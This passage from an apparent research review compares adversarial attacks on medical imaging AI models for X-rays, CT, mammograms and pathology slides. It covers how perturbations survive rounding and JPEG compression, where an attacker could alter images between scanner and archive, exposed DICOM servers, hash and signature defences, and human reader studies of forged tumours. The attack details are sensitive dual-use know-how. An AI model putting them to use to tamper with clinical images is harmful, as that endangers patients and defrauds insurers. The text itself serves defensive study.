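As with the shrunken X-ray, an attacker can get around 8-bit rounding by changing fewer pixels by one full level each. In a linear model, changing 38% of the pixels this way would match a change of 0.38 of a level everywhere, and the effect is larger if the attacker picks the pixels with the steepest gradients. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, found that attacks on breast tissue tiles worked consistently when only 20% of the pixels changed. Their test limited the number of altered pixels but not the size of each change, so it doesn't show that one level would have been enough.

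In a separate test, every attack succeeded with pixel changes of no more than 0.5, evidently on a scale of 0 to 255. Foote and colleagues describe this as the smallest change that can alter a pixel value. Under common rounding rules, about half of the changes of exactly 0.5 would become a change of one full level and the others would disappear. Foote and colleagues do not report whether the attacks still worked after the images were saved and reopened.

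Yao (2022), in *Combating Extreme Adversarial Vulnerabilities in WSI Classification*, caused massive classification errors by changing at most 0.2% of a slide's pixels by 3 RGB values. The attack used the slide model's attention to choose which tiles to alter. If the 3 refers to 8-bit levels, the perturbation would not be lost to rounding and would survive in any 8-bit file that stores pixel values exactly.

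### JPEG compression

Slide files often use JPEG compression, which does not store pixel values exactly. The software separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at a lower resolution. It then divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is larger for most fine patterns.

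At a quality setting of 90, the rounding steps for brightness typically range from 2 to 24. A random-looking perturbation that moves every pixel up or down by one level typically changes the strength of each pattern by about 1, which is less than half of most steps. If the image has already been through the same compression, most of these changes therefore round back to the original values. Raising all 64 pixels in a block by one level changes the block's average-brightness value by 8, more than two and a half times its step of 3, so a broad, smooth perturbation survives much better than a fine-grained one. Patterns that alternate in colour between neighbouring pixels also survive poorly because the compression stores colour at a lower resolution, which removes some of the extra room that colour gives an attacker.

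An attacker who knows the compression settings can include them in the search for a perturbation and favour patterns that survive compression. Compression also offers little protection against AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from the image, because JPEG cannot restore that detail.

Compressing every incoming image as a defence could also make the model less accurate on images that haven't been attacked. Cui and colleagues tested models fine-tuned to draw a box around a named structure. Compression artefacts lowered the models' accuracy by 32.9 percentage points, more than any other perturbation tested.

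## Imaging practice: who can alter an image and what can be checked afterwards

Where the attacker adds a perturbation determines whether it has to survive rounding, compression and resizing. It also affects who could carry out the attack, whether a clinician would see the altered image, and what evidence would remain.

### Access points from scanner to reader

A radiology scanner's workstation sends each image over the hospital network to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the central archive from which AI software and radiologists' viewers retrieve it. *Medical Device Image*, a 2019 briefing from the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists the workstation, the network link, the archive and the web server as places where an attacker could tamper with scans. Pathology has similar digital stages, and *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models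 using microscopic perturbations* (2026) also describes a physical attack, in which someone puts a faint pattern on the slide holder or on the coverslip, the thin glass over the tissue.

| Stage | Radiology | Pathology | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before capture | – | Coverslip or slide holder | Access to laboratory supplies and a pattern that survives scanning |
| Capture | Scanner workstation | Slide scanner workstation | Control of that computer |
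| Transmission | Link to the archive | Link to the archive, or a web upload for a second opinion | A position on the network and unprotected traffic |
| Storage | PACS | PACS, manufacturer's archive or cloud storage | Permission to replace files, or a server that does not ask for it |
| Preprocessing | Windowing and resizing | Format conversion, tiling and colour normalisation | Control of the software |
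| Reading | Radiologist's viewer | Pathologist's viewer | Control of the viewer, which affects only the human reader |

An attacker who alters the archived file changes the image that both the model and the clinician receive, so the perturbation has to be faint. If the attacker alters only the model's copy, no clinician sees the change, so the perturbation can be much stronger. But someone who controls the preprocessing software could probably change the model's written result directly, which would be easier than computing a perturbation.

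Adversarial attacks are most useful to people who can supply or alter images but cannot reach the model. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about anyone who submits data to a medical model. For instance, a clinic that sends images to an insurer already has the files, so it can alter them without breaking into any system.

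If a hospital's AI software reads a scan minutes after capture, altering the archived file the next day will not change the software's result, but it could still affect a later comparison, a research study or an insurance claim.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) describe a penetration test (an authorised break-in) at a working hospital. They secretly connected a small device between a CT scanner's workstation and the PACS network, a position SecurityWeek also describes, and intercepted and manipulated scans on their way to the archive.

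Their software adds or removes lung cancers, so it changes what the scan shows instead of adding adversarial noise. A device in the same position could also add such noise, most easily as a universal perturbation computed in advance.

### File formats and archives

DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is both a file format and a set of rules for sending files between machines. A DICOM file holds the pixels together with details of the patient and the scan. Radiology departments exchange more than 90% of their images in DICOM, according to *The evolving role of DICOM in digital pathology*, a summary by Dayal published by the scanner maker Leica Biosystems.

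File formats are less uniform in pathology than in radiology. DICOM has supported whole-slide images since 2010 (*The Iris File Extension*, 2025), but most slide scanners still write their manufacturers' own formats (*Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*, 2025). The first slide scanner with US approval to produce DICOM files directly dates from 2024. Italian law requires DICOM for radiology archives but not yet for pathology (*Toward a regional digital pathology network in Tuscany*, 2026).

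Unusual file formats offer little protection because free software can open many of them, and converting them creates an extra access point. Canavan (2025), writing in a trade magazine, describes software that converts slides from any scanner into a smaller common format and serves them from local or cloud storage. An attacker who controlled that software could alter every slide that passed through it. If the conversion discards detail, it might also weaken a perturbation added earlier.

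Some hospitals now store radiology and pathology images in the same archive. Radiology and pathology share a PACS at the University of Michigan, according to Yousif, Napora and colleagues (2025) in *Maintaining and broadening DICOM adoption in digital pathology*. They belong to the working group that develops DICOM for pathology, and they describe encryption and access controls as part of a hospital's wider security strategy. A weakness or safeguard in a shared archive applies to both X-rays and slides.

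### Image servers on the public internet

DICOM's network rules let a server require a login but don't make this mandatory. A connecting program identifies itself with an "application entity title", which it sends unencrypted and which anyone can imitate. After connecting, the program can use commands such as C-FIND to search for patients, C-GET to download images and C-STORE to upload them.

In January 2026, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues searched the internet for servers that answer DICOM requests (*Is That Really My X-Ray?*, 2026). Their software asked for a connection without offering a login, then sent C-ECHO, a command that only checks whether the server responds. They found 6,646 apparent DICOM hosts and discarded 2,625 as likely decoys or faulty responses. Of the remaining 4,021 hosts, 3,979 accepted both the connection and the command without encryption or a login, and 42 refused the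 connection.

For ethical reasons, Yaben and colleagues did not test whether a stranger could download or replace an image on these servers. They installed products from five vendors on their own computers, and in the basic installations any program that connected could use every DICOM command. They traced only five of the exposed addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, so we don't know how many of the servers hold images in clinical use.

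*A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a study by the security company TrendAI, counted 3,627 exposed servers in November and December 2025. This total is similar to the one from Yaben and colleagues, but the two studies did not filter out decoys in the same way. About a third of TrendAI's servers gave no software identifier, and Yaben and colleagues treated a missing identifier as a sign of a decoy. Bortsova and colleagues attribute the much older, widely repeated figure of 45 million exposed images to a 2020 investigation, although TrendAI dates it to 2024.

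TrendAI found that 31% of the exposed servers were on cloud platforms. The study did not count properly protected cloud servers, so this does not show that cloud storage is riskier. A single Microsoft Azure region held 462 of the 1,119 exposed cloud servers, which might reflect one large operator or a group of decoys rather than hundreds of hospitals.

Neither study measures pathology's exposure separately. Their server scans include slide archives that use DICOM but miss servers that store slides in other formats and offer them only through a web portal. Even on an open DICOM server, an attacker would have to download an image, compute a perturbation, upload the result and get the AI software to read that version instead of the original.

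### Does standardised imaging help an attacker?

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that medical imaging is unusually easy to attack because hospitals capture images in fixed positions with established exposure settings. An attacker therefore doesn't have to allow for the changes in light and distance that can affect an attack on a road sign seen by a self-driving car.

The argument's comparison of medicine with driving does not separate radiology from pathology, because slide scanners also use controlled light and a fixed magnification. More importantly, an attacker who alters a stored file does not have to account for how the next image will be captured, and this is as true of a holiday photograph on a computer as of an X-ray in an archive.

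Standardisation should matter more for a universal perturbation, which has to work on images the attacker has not seen. Chest X-rays show the heart and lungs in roughly the same places, so the gradient at a given pixel may point in the same direction for many patients. Suppose the gradients all have the same magnitude, and at each pixel a share p of images has the more common sign. In a linear approximation, a fixed pattern that follows the more common sign has this average effect:

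$$\frac{\text{effect of the fixed pattern}}{\text{effect of a separate perturbation for each image}} = p-(1-p) = 2p-1$$

If 75% of images agree at each pixel, the fixed pattern has half the effect of perturbations computed separately for each image. If only 50% agree, the effects cancel out. Tissue tiles have no standard layout, which might bring the share that agrees closer to 50%. But that share also depends on the model, and a successful universal attack on pathology foundation models shows that a standard layout is not essential.

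Variation in capture also affects a pattern on a coverslip. At 0.5 μm per pixel, moving the coverslip by 0.05 mm shifts the pattern by 100 pixels, so the pattern would have to work in almost any position. It would also have to survive the scanner's optics and any colour normalisation.

Radiology is also less uniform than the argument assumes. MRI brightness depends on the scanner and settings, and Mirsky and colleagues note that CT scanners leave distinct noise patterns. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* (2025) describes staff scanning body regions with preset protocols designed for other regions. These differences, like variations in staining between laboratories, could make an attack pattern computed at another hospital less effective. They offer little protection against an attacker who has the model's weights and computes a new perturbation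 for each image.

Shared models and data may help an attacker more than standardised capture does. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most successful medical image models started from a small set of networks pretrained on ImageNet, and that developers often publish their designs. In both radiology and pathology, public datasets make it easier to train a surrogate similar to the target model. Bortsova and colleagues took both their chest X-rays and their lymph node tiles from public collections.

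In pathology, many hospitals could also build on the same downloadable foundation model, as Liu and colleagues assumed in their one-tile attack. An attacker could download that model too, regardless of differences in staining. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers keep design details private and avoid relying only on public data and standard pretrained networks. Private training data can make a close surrogate harder to build, but the advice conflicts with the openness that lets outside researchers check a medical model.

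### Hashes and digital signatures

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, propose computing a hash of each image at capture and storing it securely. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel value produces a different code. Investigators could later compare the stored hash with the hash of the data the model received, which would reveal changes too small to see. The method works for both X-rays and slides.

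A hash check fails if the attack happens before the software computes the hash. A compromised scanner workstation or a patterned coverslip would produce an altered image with a valid hash. The check also fails if the attacker can replace both the image and its stored hash. A digital signature helps with the second problem, because creating a valid one requires a secret key. But it gives an insurer little protection against fraud by the hospital if the hospital controls the key.

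DICOM supports signatures. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), the current security part of the standard, includes a profile under which a system must guard stored images against tampering and check signatures "wherever possible". Manufacturers can choose whether to claim conformance with the profile. Yaben and colleagues found that many products leave even basic protections, such as logins, switched off by default.

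Legitimate edits to an image file can cause false alarms in checks for tampering. *DICOM header editing, between possibilities and regulatory bounds* (Kuehnel, 2025) describes how clinics and researchers edit the descriptive data in DICOM files and calls for better records of those edits. A hash of the whole file would change after such an edit even if the pixels stayed the same, so a hospital would need a separate hash for the pixels.

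Compression during format conversion can change a slide's pixels, so the conversion software would have to check the original hash, then sign a new one for its output. Windowing, resizing and colour normalisation cause the same problem just before the image reaches the model. A file with complete, well-organised information may not be genuine. *Digital Pathology Standards* (2025), a critical reply to the DICOM working group, warns that embedding changeable data in image files can create an "illusion of integrity" if nobody checks it against the source system.

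### Rescanning a slide and repeating a scan

A digital pathology image has a physical original, the glass slide. *Anonymization of whole slide images in histopathology for research and education* contrasts CT, which has been digital from the start, with pathology, where much of the work still involves physical tissue. If staff suspect that someone has altered a slide's file, they can scan the glass again and run the model on the new image, which won't contain a perturbation that existed only in the old file.

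If staff rescan a pathology slide to check for tampering, the new scan will not match the original pixel for pixel, because focus and position vary slightly. They have to compare the model's results instead. A different result does not prove an attack, since ordinary differences between scanners can also affect pathology models. Matching results do not rule out an attack either, because a pattern on the coverslip would appear in both scans and a compromised scanner could alter both. Using another scanner and replacing the coverslip would make the check stronger. Rescanning is impossible if the slide is missing, and less reliable if it has broken or the stain has faded.

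A pathologist can also bypass the digital system by looking at the glass slide under a microscope. Diagnoses from glass and digital slides agree more than 90% of the time, according to *Relevance of the College of American Pathologists guideline for validating whole slide*, although smears of loose cells have been harder to read digitally. Ordinary disagreements can still hide rare attacks. If 10 of 10,000 slides had been attacked and readers disagreed about 5% of the others, the hospital would have to investigate about 500 ordinary disagreements along with the 10 attacks.

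Radiology has no equivalent of the glass slide, which can be rescanned to check a pathology image. Repeating an X-ray or CT exposes the patient to more radiation, and the new image shows the patient at a different time. A tumour may have grown, pneumonia may have cleared, and the patient will not be lying in exactly the same position. Repeating an MRI avoids the radiation, but the patient may still have changed since the first scan. A repeat scan may still lead to the right treatment, but it cannot establish what the first image originally showed.

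The closest equivalent in CT is the raw data, meaning the X-ray measurements from which the computer reconstructed the scan. Running the reconstruction again with the same software and settings should reproduce the original image without exposing the patient to more radiation. However, these files are large, and scanners often keep them only briefly. An attacker who controls the scanner's workstation might also delete or alter them. Backups or copies sent to another hospital can serve the same purpose for both image types if they were made before the attack.

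### Earlier images and second readers

An earlier scan can show whether an image belongs to the right patient. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that X-rays and other medical images can be as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could catch someone who submits another person's image. This comparison would not catch an adversarial attack, because the perturbation leaves those distinctive features in place.

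A sudden change in the model's result between two scans might raise suspicion of tampering, but disease can also change quickly. New patients have no earlier images, and an intruder with access to the archive could alter the earlier scan too. In pathology, an earlier biopsy samples different tissue, so it is a weaker reference than an earlier X-ray of the same chest.

A second reader can catch the model's mistake, because an adversarial attack doesn't change what the image means to a human. The reader should give an opinion before seeing the model's result, which might influence that opinion. This check is weakest for borderline cases, where specialists already disagree. Finlayson and colleagues warned that an attacker could choose those cases, making it very hard to show that the model was wrong.

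Second readers are much less reliable if the attacker has changed what the image shows. Mirsky and colleagues asked three radiologists to read CT scans in which lung cancers had been added or removed. Even after being warned about the tampering, they misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancers and 87% of those with cancers removed. Software that looks for signs of tampering could help, but a hospital would need to test it against attackers who know how it works.

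### Motives for an attack

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues focused on financial motives for attacks. They imagined an insurer that pays to remove a mole only if an AI model classifies a photograph of it as melanoma. A dishonest clinic might first submit photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer began checking patients' identities, the clinic could instead add a perturbation to the correct patient's photograph. The same reasoning would apply to X-rays or biopsy slides if insurers used models to check them.

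Drug and device companies could have a similar motive. If regulators accepted a model's measurements as evidence, a company could add perturbations to the images taken after treatment to make the treatment seem to work. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that some people might do this because they sincerely believe in a product with borderline results.

These scenarios involve insiders who already have the images, so closing exposed servers would not stop them. They would often lack the weights of the insurer's or regulator's model and would need a surrogate model. The scenarios also depend on institutions letting models decide with little human review. Insiders have less reason to attempt an adversarial attack where simpler fraud still works, such as billing for a more expensive service than the patient received.

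Mirsky and colleagues list other motives, including influencing an election, sabotaging research, murder and ransom. Most of these depend on deceiving a doctor or a patient, so a perturbation that changes only the model's output would serve them only if clinicians followed the model's advice. Ransom is an exception, because an attacker could alter a few images and demand payment for revealing which ones. Reliable hashes would prevent this by letting the hospital find the altered files itself.

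### Reported attacks

In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found an advanced adversarial attack in health care. Yaben and colleagues (2026) and TrendAI (late 2025) discuss image manipulation as a threat, but neither describes a real case in which someone added adversarial noise to a patient's image. The hospital test by Mirsky and colleagues was an authorised experiment.

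The attacks hospitals have reported are of other kinds. Yaben and colleagues cite the 2024 ransomware attacks on Ascension Health and Change Healthcare, which forced hospitals to cancel procedures and divert ambulances.

Yaben and colleagues also ran two decoy DICOM servers for 324 days. They recorded 15 attempts to list all patient records, 12 of them from one academic institution, and no C-GET downloads. The decoys were easy to recognise, so a skilled attacker may have left without trying anything. The paper's list of commands for the decoy software does not include C-STORE, so the experiment may not have been able to record an attempt to upload an altered image.

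The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. An attacked image looks normal, and the model's wrong answer looks like an ordinary error. A hospital may have no way to tell an attack from an ordinary error unless it has a trusted hash, an untouched copy or the original slide.

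## Whether human readers can see the change

A clinician who opens an attacked image has no original to compare it with, so they can notice the perturbation only if it looks out of place. Most of the white-box attacks on X-rays and tissue tiles changed each pixel by less than one grey level out of 255, which nobody is likely to see. An attacker without the model's weights usually needs a larger change, and its visibility then depends on whether the noise lies over smooth lung or crowded nuclei.

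### The same noise on X-rays and tissue tiles

Bortsova and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using chest X-rays from the public ChestX-ray14 dataset, lymph node tiles from PatchCamelyon, and 88,702 colour photographs of the retina. On each dataset they trained two CNN designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, from random weights. They computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on surrogate models trained on the same images as the targets, which helps the attacker.

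The table gives the AUC for X-rays and tiles, averaged over all pairings of the two designs. The SSIM values are for perturbations computed on Inception-v3, and those for DenseNet-121 differ by no more than 0.02.

| ε on a −1 to 1 scale | Share of full range | Attack | X-ray AUC | Tile AUC | X-ray SSIM | Tile SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | FGSM | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
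| 0.01 | 0.5% | PGD | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 1% | FGSM | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 1% | PGD | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.04 | 2% | FGSM | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 0.04 | 2% | PGD | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.06 | 3% | FGSM | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 0.06 | 3% | PGD | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Bortsova and colleagues found that adversarial noise with an ε of 0.02, or about 2.55 grey levels, was subtle but already visible on X-rays and almost imperceptible on pathology tiles and retinal photographs. PGD attacks at this ε lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.57 on X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.56 on tiles, both close to chance.

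The shuffled-noise control had little effect. It left the tile AUC at 0.87 at every budget and never lowered the X-ray AUC below 0.72. The arrangement of the changes therefore caused nearly all the damage, even at budgets where the noise was easy to see.

Making the noise more visible did not always make the attack stronger. On X-rays, raising ε from 0.04 to 0.06 lowered the SSIM under FGSM from 0.82 to 0.67, but the AUC stayed at about 0.5. On pathology tiles, PGD perturbations computed on DenseNet-121 left the AUC of Inception-v3 at 0.75 for every ε from 0.02 to 0.06, according to supplementary results from Bortsova and colleagues.

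### Why the noise shows more on X-rays

Bortsova and colleagues suggest that differences in colour, homogeneity, contrast and resolution could explain why a perturbation of the same size (ε) is more visible on some images than on others, but they did not test these factors separately.

People find a faint pattern harder to see when it overlaps with strong detail of a similar size. This may be why an adversarial change is easier to see in a chest X-ray, much of which varies only gradually, than in a tissue tile, which is full of such detail.

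Colour may also help to hide noise. In a grey image, a change of ε is a change in brightness, but in a colour tile, red may rise while green falls, which partly cancels the change in brightness. If the three channels changed in independent directions, the typical change in brightness would be about two-thirds of ε, using common weights for how bright each colour looks. The rest would be a shift in colour, and people see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness.

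Low resolution could make an attack on an X-ray easier to see. Bortsova and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 256 × 256 pixels, and enlarging such an image to fill a screen also enlarges the noise. An attack on a full-size hospital X-ray might look different.

The SSIM values seem to support the visual impression, although SSIM does not reliably match what people see. Under FGSM, a tile at an ε of 0.06 keeps about the same SSIM as an X-ray at 0.02. By that measure, an attacker could change tiles three times as much as X-rays, which would lower the AUC to 0.33, compared with 0.55 on X-rays. But at an ε of 0.02, FGSM gave the retinal photographs a lower SSIM (0.92) than the X-rays (0.95), even though Bortsova and colleagues found the noise most noticeable on X-rays. They also point out that no accepted SSIM threshold separates visible from invisible noise.

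The visual judgements are also limited, because the paper's first authors made them on a subset of the images, with the original and attacked versions side by side. A clinician would see only the attacked version and might miss noise that they noticed. But a radiologist might be better at spotting the noise, knowing what ordinary image noise looks like and being able to zoom in or narrow the window to increase the contrast. Bortsova and colleagues consider a blinded study with medical experts the best test, but they did not run one.

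### Are medical images still easy to attack?

Ma and colleagues claim that medical images are easier to attack than photographs. Their evidence comes from white-box attacks, which need only tiny changes. Bortsova and colleagues reply that black-box perturbations became visible before they worked well, and conclude that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without the model's weights.

Their results also show why ranking image types by ε alone is misleading. Under FGSM at an ε of 0.01, the X-ray models kept 44% of their above-chance AUC and the tile models kept 54%. At 0.02, they kept 20% and 16%. The two image types were about equally vulnerable at the same ε, but the noise was harder to see on tiles. The tiles were therefore the easier target for an attacker limited by visibility rather than by ε.

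Bortsova and colleagues warn that the perturbation budget (ε) that works best in one application may also be the most visible there. They did not find this trade-off between X-rays and pathology tiles. At an ε of 0.02, the tile models lost at least as much performance as the X-ray models, and the noise was fainter on the tiles. This comparison is rough because the X-ray figure is an average over 15 outputs, while the tile models had a single task. The results also varied with the surrogate's training data and design.

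### When a doctor noticed noise on tissue

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried to measure the point at which noise on a pathology tile becomes visible. They took three kidney cancer tiles and attacked each with PGD at 50 strengths, from 0 to 0.5. A medical doctor who did not know the strengths labelled each image as having detectable noise or not. They then fitted a logistic curve to the answers:

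$$P(\text{noise noticed}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\varepsilon)}}$$

The constants a and b determine the position and steepness of the curve. The usual threshold is −a/b, the ε at which the probability reaches one half. The reported threshold is 0.19 for noise computed on the ResNet and 0.13 for noise computed on the ViT.

These thresholds look far higher than the budgets Bortsova and colleagues used, but the intensity scales may differ. On a scale of 0 to 1, which is more likely, the thresholds are 19% and 13% of the full range, or about 48 and 33 grey levels. On a scale of −1 to 1, they would be half that, about 24 and 17 levels. Even 17 levels is more than twice the largest budget Bortsova and colleagues tried, 7.65 levels, and they reported noticeable noise on tiles at budgets within their range.

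Differences in how the two groups viewed the images could explain part of the gap. A more important reason may be that ε sets only the maximum change. Noise that moved most pixels by 48 levels would be obvious, so PGD probably stayed well below that maximum. Its modest success rate at an ε of 0.1 in the same paper also suggests that it did not make full use of large budgets. The thresholds therefore do not show that a doctor would overlook a change of 48 levels.

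The measured thresholds for human perception are well above the size of the small attacks. The largest perturbation budget in the main experiments, 0.0015, is 127 times smaller than the threshold for the ResNet and 87 times smaller than the one for the ViT. These ratios do not depend on the intensity scale, provided that both parts of the paper use the same one. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tested attacks at an ε of 0.1 but dismissed them as less relevant in practice because they considered 0.1 to be at the threshold of human perception. Both of the thresholds they measured are higher than that.

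The doctor noticed the noise at a lower ε for the ViT than for the ResNet, perhaps because of the noise's shape. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues saw that the ViT's noise followed the edges of its input squares, while the ResNet's was more irregular. A regular grid may be easier to notice on tissue, which has no straight lines. The difference could also be due to chance, since the test used only three tiles and one doctor.

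### Whether a pathologist's diagnosis changed

Foote and colleagues asked whether an attack changes what a pathologist concludes. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise tumour in 224 × 224 pixel tiles of breast tissue, with an AUC of 0.96. They then limited the perturbation by four measures: the share of pixels changed, and the average, root mean square and largest pixel change. The attacks reversed every prediction even under strict limits.

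For the human test, Foote and colleagues chose 20 tumour tiles that the model had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. A pathologist who did not know the labels judged whether each tile contained tumour, using the dataset's rule of at least five tumour cells. The researchers prepared two copies of every original and attacked tile to allow for the pathologist's own inconsistency.

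In two readings, the pathologist recognised tumour in 17 and 18 of the 20 original tiles, and in 18 of the 20 attacked tiles both times. The model had misclassified all 20 attacked tiles. The tumour evidently remained visible to the pathologist after the attack, as the strict definition of an adversarial attack requires.

The abstract describes the perturbations as imperceptible to trained pathologists. The experiment did not test that, because a pathologist could see noise on a tile and still count the tumour cells correctly. It also could not show whether an attack makes healthy tissue look cancerous, because all 20 tiles contained tumour. The totals may also hide changes in individual tiles, if the pathologist missed different tumours in the two versions.

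Foote and colleagues examined the model's internal features to check that the attack did more than scramble the image. In those features, attacked tumour tiles lay close to genuine healthy tiles, and attacked healthy tiles close to genuine tumour tiles. In the saliency maps, the strongest response moved away from tumour cells when the model missed a tumour, and towards normal cells when it reported a tumour in healthy tissue.

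They also computed a universal perturbation from 702 tumour tiles. It reversed the prediction for 319 of 376 other tumour tiles (84.8%) that the model had classified correctly. They saw no structural changes or artefacts in the attacked tiles, but they did not include this pattern in the pathologist's test. The result shows that one faint pattern can hide many tumours from the model. Because they computed and tested the pattern only on tumour tiles, the result does not show whether it can also cause false alarms.

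### Cancers added to mammograms

Forgeries that add or remove a tumour fall outside the strict definition of an adversarial attack, but they matter here because clinicians have to spot a forged structure instead of faint noise.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that forgeries are harder for radiologists to catch than faint noise. If noise makes a model report cancer in a breast that still looks healthy, a radiologist can see that the answer does not fit the image. With a forged tumour, the image and the answer agree. The argument holds only if the radiologist reads the image independently of the model.

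A generative adversarial network (GAN) created the forgeries. It consists of two networks trained against each other: one generates images, and the other classifies images as real or generated. "Adversarial" refers to this contest. One generator turned mammograms without cancer into images that looked cancerous, and another did the reverse.

The target model had an AUC of 0.82 on real mammograms. The forgeries changed the model's classification of 251 of the 363 images (69.1%) it had originally classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer worked in 42 of 44 images, while adding them worked in 209 of 319.

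Five breast radiologists then labelled each image in an equal mixture of real and forged mammograms as real, fake or uncertain. Next, they studied 100 examples that each showed a real image, its forgery and the difference between them. Finally, they judged a new mixture. The table shows the percentage of each kind that they labelled correctly.

| Reader | Years of experience | Fakes, before training | Fakes, after training | Real images, before training | Real images, after training |
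|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29 | 30 | 94 | 85 |
| 2 | 13 | 51 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| 3 | 12 | 35 | 51 | 100 | 97 |
| 4 | 7 | 71 | 70 | 94 | 95 |
| 5 | under 1 | 44 | 27 | 61 | 65 |
| Average | – | 46 | 49 | 83 | 78 |

On average, the training raised the detection of fakes by 3 points and lowered the recognition of real images by 5, although Zhou and colleagues consider it promising. Reader 2's detection of fakes rose about as much as their recognition of real images fell, so this reader seems mainly to have become more suspicious. Only Reader 3 clearly improved, detecting many more fakes while still recognizing almost as many real images as before.

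False alarms would matter much more in a clinic, where very few images would be forged. Before training, Reader 4 had the best overall result, finding 71% of the fakes and wrongly rejecting 6% of the real images. If one mammogram in 1,000 were forged, the same rates would produce about 84 false alarms for every forgery found.

The radiologists saw images of 1,728 × 1,408 pixels, reduced from originals of up to 4,096 × 3,328. Two of them also judged smaller versions. Before training, Reader 1 found 61% of the small fakes and 29% of the large ones, whereas Reader 2 found 31% and 51%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the larger fakes were harder to recognise, which fits Reader 1's pre-training results but not Reader 2's.

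None of the radiologists had to diagnose cancer, so the study does not show whether the forged tumours would have led to treatment.

### Cancers added to CT scans

Mirsky and colleagues asked radiologists for a diagnosis. Their software cuts a small cube out of a CT scan, blanks its centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The filled cube is slightly blurred, so the software adds noise measured from the same scan before pasting it back.

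Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience first read 80 lung scans without knowing that any were forged. Cancers had been added to 30 of the scans and removed from another 30, and the other 20 were genuine. The radiologists reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added cancers, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with removed cancers. They also judged that about a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some noise where a cancer had been removed.

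Mirsky and colleagues then explained the forgery and gave the radiologists another 20 scans. The paper's introduction gives misdiagnosis rates after this warning of 60% for added cancers and 87% for removed ones, but the results section gives 70% and 90%. There were only five scans of each kind, so each figure in the introduction is based on 15 readings, and one different answer would change it by nearly 7 percentage points.

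Both versions suggest that a warning helps more against added cancers than against removed ones. A removed tumour leaves the reader only normal-looking tissue to inspect. When the radiologists had to tell forged from genuine findings, their accuracy was 61% for added cancers and 39% for removed ones.

How easily readers could spot a forgery depended heavily on its quality. For comparison, Mirsky and colleagues pasted real tumours from other patients into ten healthy scans without adapting them to the surrounding anatomy. One of the radiologists recognised all ten as fake, but also rejected three of ten genuine cancers. Cut airways, mismatched noise and uneven borders made the pasted tumours conspicuous.

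### X-rays rebuilt by a diffusion model

Some attacks use an image generator but aim to leave the diagnosis unchanged. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that removes noise step by step, guided by a text prompt.

The software compresses an X-ray into a smaller representation, adds noise to it, and has the generator remove the noise and rebuild the image. The prompt is "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is an invented word. The attack adjusts only the network that converts the prompt into numbers, until the target classifier misclassifies the rebuilt X-ray. This requires the classifier's gradients, so it is a white-box attack. It limits the overall difference from the original image instead of the change to each pixel, so it has no ε.

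For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the attack lowered the AUC of a DenseNet from 0.79 to 0.39, a ResNet from 0.76 to 0.56 and an EfficientNet from 0.68 to 0.40. For 15 findings at once, it lowered the AUC of all three models from about 0.8 to between 0.44 and 0.49.

A clinician's diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the attacked images in the atelectasis task and for 73.8% in the task with 15 findings. In the clinician's judgement, the remaining images had changed in meaning, so they fell outside the strict definition, and the classifier may have labelled them correctly. Pal and colleagues do not report how many images the clinician read, and they call for a larger study with several radiologists.

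The rebuilt X-rays had an average SSIM of 0.91, compared with 0.81 for PGD and 0.52 for FGSM. Pal and colleagues conclude that their attack is both stronger and more faithful to the original, but the comparison appears unfair to the older methods. They do not state their perturbation budgets. FGSM's SSIM is far below the 0.67 that Bortsova and colleagues measured on X-rays at an ε of 0.06, which suggests a very large budget. Despite the visible noise, FGSM lowered the ResNet's AUC for atelectasis only from 0.76 to 0.73, and PGD lowered it only to 0.75. In other experiments, white-box PGD reduced accuracy on X-rays almost to zero with changes of less than one grey level.

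Their experiment also lacks a control equivalent to the shuffled noise, such as rebuilding the same images with an ordinary prompt. Compressing and rebuilding an X-ray can remove fine detail, and that alone might lower a classifier's AUC. Lost detail is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because it should push the AUC towards 0.5, and two of the atelectasis models fell to about 0.4.

### Generated tissue images

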